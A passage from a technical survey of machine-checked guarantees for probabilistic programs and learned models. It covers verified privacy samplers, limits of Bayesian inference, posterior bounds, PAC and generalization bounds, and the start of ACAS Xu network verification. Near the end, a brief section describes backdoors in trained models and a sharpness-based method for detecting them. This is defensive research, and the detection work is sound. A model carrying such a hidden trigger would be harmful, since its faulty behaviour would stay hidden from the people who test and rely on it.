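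Proving that Gaussian noise protects privacy takes more mathematics. The ratio between the two probabilities in the inequality above has no upper limit for Gaussian noise, so SampCert uses zero-concentrated differential privacy, which limits a kind of average of the ratio. At one point the proof needs the fact that the sum

$$\sum_{k} e^{-(k-c)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

over all whole numbers k is never larger than it is at c = 0. For σ = ½, the sum is about 1.271 at c = 0 and 1.235 at c = ½. The Poisson summation formula turns the sum into a series of cosines with positive coefficients, all of which reach their maximum at c = 0. This formula comes from Fourier analysis and was already in Mathlib. Even so, SampCert contains over 12,000 lines of proof for a few short programs.

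Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the programs in its commercial Clean Rooms Differential Privacy service, according to *SampCert*, a page in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages. AWS says customers use the service to query combined data about subjects such as advertising campaigns and clinical research. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook and Shawn Bice of AWS say SampCert guarantees that the service's privacy protections are sound. This claim is broader than the theorems Reservoir lists, which cover the samplers, key results about zero-concentrated privacy and some private queries. An error elsewhere, for example in calculating how much one person can change the answer to a customer's query, could still result in too little noise.

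The proofs also assume that the random bits are fair and independent. If a faulty generator repeated an earlier sequence, someone who knew that sequence could work out the noise and subtract it, even though the theorem would still be true. The generator, the compiler, and the code that connects the samplers to the rest of the service all need checking by other means.

The proof also does not cover running time because, as with seL4, its model does not include time. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) cites a 2022 demonstration by Jin and colleagues that discrete samplers, including Canonne's, can leak information through how long they take. If larger noise takes longer to draw, anyone who times the answer learns something about the noise. A sampler whose timing reveals nothing can need significantly more random bits, and one general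 method of protection, based on random delays, gives only an approximate guarantee.

### Real numbers drawn one digit at a time

Many private statistics need only whole numbers, but much of machine learning uses continuous distributions. Liu and colleagues used Rocq to verify programs that draw from the uniform, Gaussian and Laplace distributions without rounding. Their uniform sampler returns a number before choosing any of its binary digits. The program flips a coin for the next digit only when a later step needs it, then stores the result. To find the larger of two such numbers, it compares them digit by digit until they differ, which takes two digits on average. SampCert's language is too simple for this method, which needs memory that can change and functions that take other functions as inputs.

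The proof supplies the random digits in advance, much as reparameterisation does, but it can supply only finitely many of a real number's infinitely many digits. Liu and colleagues noticed that a run of k steps can read at most k digits, so k digits are enough for that run. Their argument works for every k. Using finitely many digits replaces the integral with a sum that approximates it, and the proof accounts for the approximation error, which it can make as small as necessary.

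Because the method considers only runs of limited length, it cannot rule out that a program runs forever. Suppose a sampler with discrete outcomes should return t with probability p. The method shows that it returns t with probability at most p and anything else with probability at most 1 − p. If the program stops with probability 1, these bounds imply that it returns t with probability exactly p, but a program that ran forever would also satisfy them. For the Gaussian and Laplace samplers, Liu and colleagues rely on a pen-and-paper proof of termination by Karney, whose algorithms they used. They expect that existing methods for the same programming language could turn it into a machine-checked proof.

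## Bayesian inference: what can be computed and what can be proved

The verified samplers described so far draw random numbers without looking at data. Most statistical programs also condition, which means they update a distribution on something observed to get a posterior. A puzzle by the mathematician Elchanan Mossel shows how easily people get conditioning wrong. Someone throws a fair die until it shows 6. Given that every throw came up even, how many throws did it take on average?

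A tempting answer is 3, as for a die with only the faces 2, 4 and 6. But consider a run of n throws, all even. It has n − 1 throws that show 2 or 4, which happens with probability ⅓ each time, and then a 6, so

$$\Pr[n \text{ throws, all even}]=\left(\tfrac13\right)^{n-1}\cdot\tfrac16.$$

Adding this up over all n gives ¼, the probability that every throw is even. Conditioning discards all other runs and divides the probabilities of the remaining ones by ¼. One throw therefore has posterior probability (1/6)/(1/4) = ⅔, two throws have 2/9, and the average number of throws is 1.5. Long runs are rare in the posterior because they usually contain an odd number. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) reports that only 27% of respondents to a survey on a mathematics blog chose the right answer.

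In a probabilistic programming language, the puzzle is a loop of a few lines that throws the die, uses an "observe" command to state that the result is even, and counts the throws. The user writes only this model, and a general inference engine is supposed to work out the posterior. For the die, a crude method called rejection sampling is enough. The engine runs the loop, discards any run with an odd number, and tries again. This draws exactly from the posterior and takes four tries on average.

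### Observations with probability zero

The formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of the observation. Every exact value of a continuous quantity such as temperature has probability 0, so the formula gives 0/0. One could condition on a small range around the reading and then shrink the range, but the answer can depend on how one chooses the range.

Suppose X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and someone observes that they are equal. If this means that X − Y is within a tiny ε of 0, all values of X remain equally likely, and the posterior mean of X is ½. If it means that Y/X is within ε of 1, Y can differ from X by up to εX. This allows a wider range of Y when X is larger, so the posterior density of X is 2x and the posterior mean is ⅔.

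Andrey Kolmogorov's general definition of conditional probability (1933) does not settle such cases, because it leaves the value at any single observation open. Statisticians usually solve this problem with densities. If the model gives the observation x a density p(x | u) for each value u of the unknown quantity, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each u by p(x | u) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Requiring the posterior to change continuously with the observation also fixes a single answer, if a continuous version exists.

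### A posterior that no program can compute

A posterior can be impossible to compute even when it is unique. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs two random quantities, N and X, that a program can easily sample together. No program can compute the posterior of N given X on any set of observations with total probability above 5/6.

The construction encodes the halting problem in the digits of X. Let all computer programs be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let N be a random program number that equals n with probability (4/5) · 5⁻ⁿ. Each binary digit of X is a fair coin flip, except that if program N halts at step k, digit k is 0 with probability ⅔. Sampling is easy, since generating digit k requires running program N for only k steps.

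If program n never halts, all digits of X are fair given N = n, and the conditional density of X is 1 everywhere. If it halts, the density is 4/3 where the biased digit of x is 0 and 2/3 where it is 1. Suppose program 0 is known to loop forever, and program 1 has one fifth of its prior probability. After an observation, the ratio of program 1's posterior probability to program 0's is 0.2 if program 1 never halts, and about 0.267 or 0.133 if it does. An algorithm that could compute the posterior to a few decimal places could therefore decide whether program 1 halts, and the same comparison works for every other program. Since no algorithm can decide which programs halt, none can compute the posterior.

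The published proof needs only the posterior probability of a single value of N. The denominator in Bayes' rule is, up to a constant, a number whose base-5 digits are all 2, 3 or 4. Digit n is 3 exactly when program n never halts.

The example is artificial, but *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) expresses it as a short probabilistic program. Ackerman and colleagues showed that the difficulty remains even when the posterior varies continuously with the observation everywhere. They also proved that no conditioning tool that always finishes and never states anything false can work from every description of a distribution. For every computable distribution on pairs and every computable observation, they can write an equivalent description of the distribution from which the tool will derive no informative fact about the posterior. The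 user must therefore supply more than a program that samples from the distribution.

Requiring noise in the observation can make the posterior computable. Suppose the observation is X = U + E, where U is the ideal measurement and E is an error independent of everything else in the model. If E has a bounded density that a program can compute, then the posterior is computable, because the density of the observation given U = u is the density of E at x − u. If an error with a standard deviation of 0.001 is added to X in the example above, a bias in digit 20 barely affects the noisy reading, because changing that digit moves X by only about a millionth. A program can then approximate the posterior by running each candidate for a limited number of steps.

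This does not let us recover the noiseless posterior by making the noise very small, because no program can compute how small it must be for a given accuracy. But real instruments are noisy and report a limited number of digits. Conditioning on the first ten digits of X means conditioning on an event with positive probability, so rejection sampling works. The theorem rules out a universal inference engine for exact real-valued observations, but it is hard to think of a practical model for which it prevents inference.

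### Finite networks

A more practical obstacle is computing time, even when every variable is yes-or-no. A Bayesian network is a set of variables connected by arrows without loops. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In principle, one can compute any posterior by adding up the probabilities of all combinations.

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the networks can encode logical puzzles. For example, a puzzle might have 100 on–off switches and a list of requirements, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". The network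 represents each switch by a fair coin and uses additional nodes to compute whether all the requirements hold. The probability that they all hold is the number of valid settings divided by 2¹⁰⁰, which is positive exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the answer is also NP-hard. To see why, add a variable B to the network that is true with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, and condition on "S or B". If the puzzle has no solution, S is impossible and its posterior probability is 0. If it has at least one, S has a prior probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, far more than B's, so its posterior probability is almost 1. An estimate that is off by 0.4 is therefore enough to tell whether the puzzle has a solution. Rejection sampling doesn't help, because if there is one solution, it needs about 2¹⁰⁰ tries to produce "S or B" once. Other randomised algorithms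 can't guarantee such an estimate efficiently either, unless they can solve all NP problems efficiently, which complexity theorists doubt.

These constructions need probabilities at or very near 0 and 1. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, studied networks without such extreme probabilities. Their randomised algorithm approximates the posterior in polynomial time if the probability of each value of each variable doesn't change too much with the variables pointing to it. Specifically, the ratio of its largest to its smallest probability must be at most polynomial in the size of the network. A variable that records whether a logical requirement holds far exceeds this bound, because its probability jumps between 0 and 1. Huggins concludes that determinism is what makes inference hard, and that inference is tractable when variables are "really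 random".

Exact inference takes linear time if all the variables are discrete and the network has at most one route between any two of them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) proves that if some of the variables are continuous, inference is NP-hard even for networks of this shape, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.5 unless P = NP.

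How much a worst case of 2¹⁰⁰ steps matters depends on the models people write. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) mentions a system named Dice that exploits the structure of discrete programs to do exact inference on some with hundreds of thousands of random variables. The worst case is a poor guide to how long inference takes on those programs, but it does mean that nobody should expect one engine to be fast on every program.

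### Will the program stop?

Most inference methods run the model's program, which only makes sense if the program stops. A program that flips a coin until it gets tails could run forever, but the probability of this is 0, so the program terminates almost surely. Each sampler in SampCert has its own proof of almost-sure termination.

No tool can decide for every probabilistic program whether it stops with probability 1, and the problem is harder than the halting problem. Kaminski and Katoen's *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) shows that deciding this for one given input is exactly as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program stops on every input. The proof that it is at least as hard is short. Given an ordinary program Q, we can write a probabilistic program that picks an input at random, giving every input positive probability, and runs Q on it. The new program stops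 with probability 1 if and only if Q stops on every input.

A probabilistic program terminates almost surely if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a number of steps after which the probability that it is still running is below δ. No finite amount of running can check this for every δ, whereas if an ordinary program halts on a given input, running it long enough confirms that it does. Even a machine that could answer every ordinary halting question could not decide almost-sure termination.

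Users also care how long the program takes. A walker who starts one step from home, and is equally likely to step towards it or away from it each time, will get home with probability 1, but the average time this takes is infinite. Kaminski and Katoen found that deciding whether the average running time is finite is also undecidable, though slightly less hard in the technical sense.

### Guaranteed bounds

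Beutner and colleagues tested inference engines on a model with this kind of walk. A lost pedestrian starts between 0 and 3 km from home, with all distances equally likely, and repeatedly walks up to 1 km in a random direction along the road until reaching home. A step counter then measures the total distance walked as 1.1 km, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1 km. The task is to infer where the pedestrian started.

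The team used two standard methods, which gave clearly different posteriors, and nothing in the output indicated which one was right. Importance sampling, in the system Anglican, runs the model many times and weights each run by how well it fits the observation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, in the widely used system Pyro, uses gradients to move from one possible run to another.

Beutner and colleagues settled the matter with a tool, GuBPI, that computes upper and lower bounds on the posterior. It replaces each random number with a range and runs the program on ranges. Suppose one combination of ranges leads to a total walk between 0.9 and 1.0 km. The observation weights each such run by the normal density at the distance walked, which here lies between 0.54 and 2.42. Multiplying these limits by the probability of the combination gives a lower and an upper bound on its contribution. GuBPI adds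 up the contributions, and splitting the ranges more finely brings the bounds closer together.

The walk can have any number of steps, so the tool cannot list every run. But further steps only add distance, so once a pedestrian has walked 1.5 km, the weight can be at most 0.0013. Such bounds let the tool account for the runs it cuts short. Beutner and colleagues proved that the true posterior lies between the bounds and that, under mild conditions, the bounds can be made arbitrarily close to it.

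Pyro's samples violated the bounds, so they were wrong, while Anglican's were consistent with them. Zaiser and colleagues later traced the error to an undocumented assumption. Pyro's code seems to assume that every run draws the same number of random values, but a longer walk draws more. This is the kind of bug Aiken worried about, since the program ran normally and produced a plausible histogram.

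GuBPI took 84 minutes on this example. The usual statistical check, simulation-based calibration, ran for 32 hours without a clear result. It repeatedly draws parameters and data from the model and tests whether the inference engine recovers the parameters as often as it should. On harder models, GuBPI becomes the slower method. It exposed wrong Pyro output for a one-dimensional mixture model in 39 seconds, while calibration took an hour, but with two dimensions GuBPI took 4 hours and calibration took 1.5. GuBPI's running time grows exponentially with the number of random variables, and Beutner and colleagues recommend it mainly for testing inference code on small examples.

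"Guaranteed" here describes the mathematics, not the software. An earlier tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also computes bounds that are supposed to be certain. For one query it gave 0.34 to 0.38, while GuBPI gave 0.4137 to 0.4138, and a simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI. GuBPI could also have errors, because the proofs behind it are on paper and do not cover its code.

For programs with only whole-number variables, Zaiser and colleagues have much faster methods, implemented in a tool named Diabolo. The simplest unrolls a loop a few times and tracks the probability that it is still running. In Mossel's puzzle, runs that end within three throws, all even, have a total probability of 1/6 + 1/18 + 1/54 = 13/54. The probability that the first three throws are all 2s and 4s, so that the loop is still running, is 1/27, or 2/54. The probability of seeing only even numbers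 is therefore between 13/54 and 15/54, and the posterior probability of a single throw is at least (9/54)/(15/54) = 0.6. Each further round cuts the remaining probability to a third. For this puzzle, GuBPI took 156 seconds and Diabolo less than a thousandth of a second to produce the same bounds.

This method cannot give an upper bound on the average number of throws, because the unresolved runs might be extremely long. Diabolo's second method looks for a proof that the remaining probability shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. It puts the average between 1.499 and 1.501. Diabolo searches for the proof with a numerical solver that sometimes returns slightly wrong solutions, then checks the result in exact arithmetic. The second method worked on 37 of 43 test programs. No bound of this form exists for five of the others, and one ran out of time.

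More recent work extends what people can prove about programs that condition on data. *Bayesian Separation Logic* (2025) gives a logic for reasoning about these programs piece by piece. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) applies conditioning to whole runs of a program, so one could ask, for example, how likely a system is to ever enter an unsafe state, given the data.

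### The limit, the present error and the model

Calling an inference program "correct" can mean that its samples approach the posterior in the long run, that they are close to it now, or that the posterior describes the world. People often mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of another.

Proofs about samplers usually concern the long run. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, of which Pyro's Hamiltonian method is one, start from some setting of the unknowns and repeatedly change it at random. The rules for accepting changes ensure that, eventually, each setting turns up in proportion to its posterior probability. *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2015) proves this for a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm that runs on probabilistic programs. If Tⁿ(A) is the probability that the sample after n steps lies in A, and π is the posterior,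 then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_A\,\big|T^n(A)-\pi(A)\big|=0.$$

The theorem gives no value of n at which the difference is small. Suppose the posterior has two equally likely clusters, and the chain crosses from one to the other with probability one in a million per step. After 10,000 steps, there is a 99% chance that every sample lies in the cluster where the chain began. The samples will look steady, and the user will conclude that there is only one cluster. Running several chains from different starting points helps only if one happens to start near the other cluster.

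Practitioners use statistical tests called convergence diagnostics to detect this. In *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient diagnostic can always work. This holds even if the diagnostic is given the chain's rules, its starting point and a correct upper bound on its convergence time, and only has to distinguish a chain that is close to its limit at time t from one that is still far from it at a later time ct. As with Bayesian networks, the result concerns the worst case, and researchers have proved how fast some chains converge. But Bhatnagar and colleagues note that the proved times are often too long to be of practical use.

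Guaranteed bounds are useful because they apply to the samples a user has. If the samples violate the bounds by more than chance would explain, there is an error, whether the sampler converges to the wrong distribution or has not run for long enough.

None of these proofs establishes whether the model is true. Suppose the die in Mossel's puzzle is loaded, so that it shows 6 half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. The probability of throwing a 2 or a 4 is then 1/5 instead of 1/3, and the average number of throws needed to get a 6, given that all were even, is 1.25. A program verified for the fair die will still return 1.5, which is wrong for the loaded one. A long record of throws would reveal the bias, but only if someone checked the assumption of fairness against it.

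## Decision stumps: proving that a learner will do well on new data

A PAC bound holds for any data distribution, provided the samples are i.i.d., so it does not need the correct model of the world that Bayesian inference does. Leslie Valiant introduced PAC learning in 1984. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) gives a Lean proof of one of the simplest guarantees of this kind.

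### A threshold for a blood test

In a simple example, a blood test measures the level x of some substance, and people have a disease exactly when x is at most an unknown threshold t. A researcher knows the levels of m patients and which of them are ill, and wants a threshold h for diagnosing new patients. A rule that compares one number with one threshold is called a decision stump because it is a decision tree with a single branching point.

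The learning algorithm sets h to the highest level among the ill patients, or to 0 if no patient is ill. If the ill patients have levels 1.2, 2.9 and 3.4 and the healthy ones have 4.1 and 6.0, then h = 3.4.

The error of h is the probability that it misdiagnoses a new patient. Because h never exceeds t, it goes wrong only for ill people whose level is above h. If μ is the distribution of levels in the population, then

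$$\mathrm{err}(h)=\mu\big((h,t]\big),$$

the probability that a level is greater than h and at most t.

The researcher might be unlucky and recruit only healthy patients, so no algorithm can guarantee a small error every time. A class of rules is PAC learnable if there are an algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution and every true rule in the class, the algorithm uses m(ε, δ) examples to find a rule with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples can't depend on the distribution or the true rule, because the researcher knows neither.

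### The proof and its missing point

The usual proof has two cases. If at most a fraction ε of people are ill, then every h between 0 and t has an error of at most ε. Otherwise, the proof uses the point θ to the left of t at which the interval from θ to t has probability exactly ε. If the level of any training patient lies in this interval, that patient is ill, so h is at least θ. All of h's mistakes then lie between θ and t, so its error is at most ε.

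The algorithm can therefore fail only if every training patient misses the interval. Each patient misses it with probability 1 − ε, so all m miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. This is at most δ when

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right side is 28.4, so 29 patients are enough. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the number to 299. Reducing δ, the chance of failure, requires fewer extra patients. With ε still at 0.1, 132 patients are enough to reduce δ to one in a million.

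The proof requires the data to be both independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Multiplying the probabilities requires independence. If the researcher measured one patient 29 times, all 29 readings would miss the interval with probability 0.9. Training patients and new patients must also come from the same distribution. Otherwise, the interval could be rare in the training data and common afterwards, as can happen when the population changes after deployment.

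The theorem also assumes that the labels follow a threshold perfectly. If someone records a healthy patient with a level of 50 as ill, h will be at least 50 no matter how many correct examples the researcher adds.

This proof has a gap, because a suitable θ may not exist. In the counterexample by Tassarotti and colleagues, every level is 0 or 1 with equal probability, t = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. The interval from θ to 0.5 has probability ½ if θ = 0 and 0 if θ is any larger, so it never has probability ¼. Such distributions are common, since any instrument that rounds its readings produces one.

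The theorem is still true, and the Lean proof repairs the argument by asking less of θ. It replaces the single equation with two inequalities:

$$\mu\big([\theta,t]\big)\ge\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu\big((\theta,t]\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

The two intervals differ only in whether they include θ. The first inequality makes it likely enough that some patient falls in the interval, and the second keeps the error small if one does. Tassarotti and colleagues define θ as the least upper bound of all x for which μ([x, t]) ≥ ε, and prove that it satisfies both inequalities.

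They also changed the first case to μ((0, t]) ≤ ε. Their counterexample now falls under this case, because the algorithm always returns h = 0 and never makes a mistake. If the levels are instead 1 and 2 and the threshold is 1.5, the new θ is 1, the interval including θ has probability ½, and the interval without it has probability 0. The algorithm then fails only if every patient has level 2, which has probability (½)ᵐ, below the (¾)ᵐ that the proof allows.

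The proof needs only two facts about what the algorithm computes: h never exceeds t, and h is at least as large as every positive example. Both were trivial to prove, but about a quarter of the formalisation is spent proving that sets and functions are measurable.

### Twenty-eight examples or twenty-nine

Tassarotti and colleagues state their theorem in prose for n training examples, with the condition

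$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}-1.$$

The prose statement is false for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The right side is then 27.4, so 28 examples should be enough to keep the probability of an error above 0.1 to at most 0.05. But if levels are uniform between 0 and 1 and t = 0.5, the error exceeds 0.1 exactly when no patient has a level between 0.4 and 0.5. With 28 patients, this has probability 0.9²⁸, or about 0.052.

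The Lean theorem is true because its n is one less than the number of training examples. The training set has the type "vec H n", and Tassarotti and colleagues give it the distribution of n + 1 independent draws. The last step of the proof shows that (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹ ≤ δ. So n = 28 stands for 29 patients, and 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. The "− 1" in the condition accounts for the extra example, but the prose version includes the "− 1" even though its n already counts every example.

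A researcher who trusted the prose would get 94.8% confidence instead of 95%, which hardly matters. A similar mismatch in another theorem could matter a great deal, and Lean would not detect it, because Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, not that a reader has understood what "n" means. Anyone who relies on a verified theorem has to read the definitions as well as the statement.

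Authors can make this easier by listing the differences themselves. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) lists them in an appendix. For example, one theorem is slightly more general in Lean than in the paper, and a later extension has no machine-checked proof.

The code for the stump proof, *stump-learnable*, works only with Lean 3.4.2, while current projects use Lean 4. Newer libraries, such as the one in *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026), cover far more of learning theory.

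### MLCert: bounds for trained networks

A stump has one adjustable number, and the theorem about it assumes perfect labels. *Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) proves bounds for neural networks without assuming that the labels follow any rule. Its system, MLCert, uses Coq (now called Rocq).

MLCert's bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality. The accuracy of a fixed model on m independent examples is an average of m zeros and ones. The inequality implies that this measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2ε²m).

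This holds only if nobody used the examples to choose the model, whereas training selects a model because it does well on them. Bagnall and Stewart therefore prove a bound for all possible models at once. If there are N of them, the probability that any one looks better than it is by more than ε is at most N times as large:

$$\Pr\big[\text{training accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}>\varepsilon\big]\ \le\ N\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}.$$

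Setting the right side to δ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

N is finite because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A network whose weights take up b bits in total is one of at most 2ᵇ possible networks.

Bagnall and Stewart used TensorFlow to train two small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the EMNIST collection. Each had one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units. They used 240,000 images for training and 40,000 for testing. The guarantees below are lower bounds on true accuracy, with δ set to one in a billion.

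| Bits per weight | Total bits | Training accuracy | Guarantee from training data | Test accuracy | Guarantee from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,944 | 92.5% | 77% | 92.6% | 91% |
| 16 | 127,104 | 95.8% | 53% | 95.7% | 94% |

For the 2-bit network, ln N is 15,944 × 0.693, or about 11,050, and ln(1/δ) is about 21. Dividing their sum by 480,000 and taking the square root gives ε = 0.152, so the guarantee is 92.5% − 15.2% = 77.3%. Nearly all of this margin comes from the number of possible networks, so storing the weights more precisely makes the guarantee from training data much worse, even though it improves the network.

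The test images had no part in choosing the network, so N drops out of the formula and the margin is only 1.6 points for both networks. Bagnall and Stewart still see a use for the other bound because it needs no test set, which helps when data are scarce, and because people often misuse test sets by using them to choose models.

A small increase in the margin corrects for such misuse if someone counts the models. Choosing the best of 1,000 models on the same test set multiplies the probability of failure by at most 1,000, and raising the margin from 1.6 to 1.9 points is enough to compensate. Counting is harder when developers look at each test result before designing the next model, because the candidates are no longer fixed in advance.

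MLCert treats training as an unknown function from data to weights, so its theorem covers networks trained in TensorFlow without any proof about TensorFlow's code. Bugs in that code could lower a network's accuracy but would not invalidate the bound.

The figures in the table are only partly machine-checked. Coq verified the limit on the gap between measured and true accuracy, but unverified code measured the accuracy. MLCert also takes two textbook inequalities as axioms.

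### Why the bounds are often empty

The same formula gives useless bounds for larger networks. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has about 11.7 million parameters. At 32 bits each, ln N is about 260 million. CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, has 50,000 training images, so ε is about 51. The formula therefore guarantees only that the network's error on new images is at most 5,100 percentage points above its training error. This bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing ε to 0.1 would take 13 billion images.

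Bounds based on the size of the weights instead of their number can be even looser. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed such a bound on the error of two networks. It was about 3 × 10⁸ percent on the digit collection MNIST, where the test error was 0.5%, and 4 × 10²¹ percent on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 5.8%.

These bounds are loose because they have to cover every network that training could have produced, including ones that merely memorise the training data. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced such a network in *Escaping Parameter Space* by interfering with training so that images of the same class no longer lay close together in the last hidden layer. The network still classified all its training images correctly but no longer generalised. A bound that depends only on training accuracy and the number of parameters is the same for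 this network as for a good one with the same size and training accuracy, so it must be weak for both.

One remedy is to base each model's bound on the length of its description instead of on the number of possible models. If people fix a code for describing models before seeing the data, then for a model that takes C bits to describe, roughly C × 0.693 replaces ln N in the formula. A large network can then have a useful bound if it compresses well.

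Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to language models with billions of parameters. They fine-tuned the models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. Only the change from the original model counts towards C, and they compressed this change to as little as one adjustable number. With 10,000 training problems, a 100-bit change and many sampled answers per problem, their formula gives a margin of about 6 points at 95% confidence. If the change were a million 16-bit numbers, the margin would be over 2,000 points.

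Their guaranteed accuracies were within 6–11% of the measured ones. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, so the guarantee came with some loss of performance. The calculation can leave out the original model only if that model is independent of the sample of problems. If its earlier training had included those problems, the theorem would not apply.

PAC-Bayes bounds, a related approach, apply to a model chosen at random from many. The margin depends on how far training moves the probabilities of choosing each model from those fixed beforehand. But *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) reports that the best such bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary test set. It also reports that on tasks as hard as CIFAR-10, the method becomes equivalent to splitting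 the data into training and test sets, with added complexity.

Much of the recent progress comes from using held-out data more openly. Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of a large network f by comparing it with a second model h that is easier to certify:

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\ \le\ \mathrm{err}(h)+\Pr\big[f(x)\ne h(x)\big].$$

The inequality holds because f can be wrong only if h is also wrong or the two disagree. Estimating how often they disagree takes only unlabelled data. This method gave error bounds of 1.78% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10 for the two networks whose weight-based bounds were enormous. In both cases, the best h was a network trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest.

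Göring and colleagues train additional networks, each on four fifths of the data, and use the remaining fifth to check them. They bound the final network's error by adding three quantities, each with a margin for chance:

- how often a nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong on the held-out fifth, where this classifier labels an image by looking at the training images most similar to it in the network's last hidden layer;
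- how often this classifier disagrees with the network it came from;
- how often that network disagrees with the final one, which trained on all the data.

The resulting bound for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 8.0 points above its test error, and the bound for a larger ResNet-50 guaranteed an error of at most 12.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the ResNet-50's error was guaranteed to be at most 44.6%. Replacing the first two quantities with a count of the additional network's mistakes on the held-out fifth would give a bound at least as tight. The nearest-neighbour step is more useful for finding out why a network generalises than for certifying that it does.

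Göring and colleagues got their tightest results from DINOv2, an image model pretrained on other data. On CIFAR-10, the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier using its features was guaranteed to be at most 1.4%, and the measured error was 0.9%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the guarantee was 23.1% and the measured error 20.9%. Because the features were not trained on the target data, these are test-set bounds for a simple classifier.

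An ordinary test on held-out data gives an error bound that is hard to improve on. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, enough for Hoeffding's inequality to give a margin of 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence. With that margin, the network whose error Bazinet and colleagues certified to be at most 17.36% would have a guaranteed error of at most about 7.4%. The other bounds are loose because training accuracy gives too little information about performance on new data, and a fresh sample provides the rest. The proof assistant does not loosen them, since the same formulas give the same numbers on paper.

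Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* that a model can have high test accuracy and still contain a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. They propose changing the weights slightly, many times in a row, and measuring how much the loss on the training data rises. This method gives a warning rather than a guarantee, but in their experiments it flagged backdoored models that test accuracy missed.

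A PAC bound can't rule out a backdoor either, because images with the trigger may be rarer than the errors the bound allows. Ruling out a backdoor requires a proof about the trained network that covers every image with the trigger.

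## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a trained network

The standard example of a proof about a trained network concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid an intruding aircraft. The system originally stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to prove that these networks give sensible advice.

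Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft in feet per second. Each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has its own network. The network outputs scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

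Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead checked ten properties that cover whole ranges of inputs. The third states that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with angles in radians and s for the scores,

$$\begin{aligned}&1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad |\theta|\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960\\ &\Longrightarrow\quad s_{\text{clear}}>\min\left(s_{\text{weak left}},\,s_{\text{weak right}},\,s_{\text{strong left}},\,s_{\text{strong right}}\right).\end{aligned}$$

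Under these conditions the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at over 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. The property therefore tests whether the network is consistent more than whether its advice would help, which also depends on how the aircraft fly.

### Splitting on ReLUs

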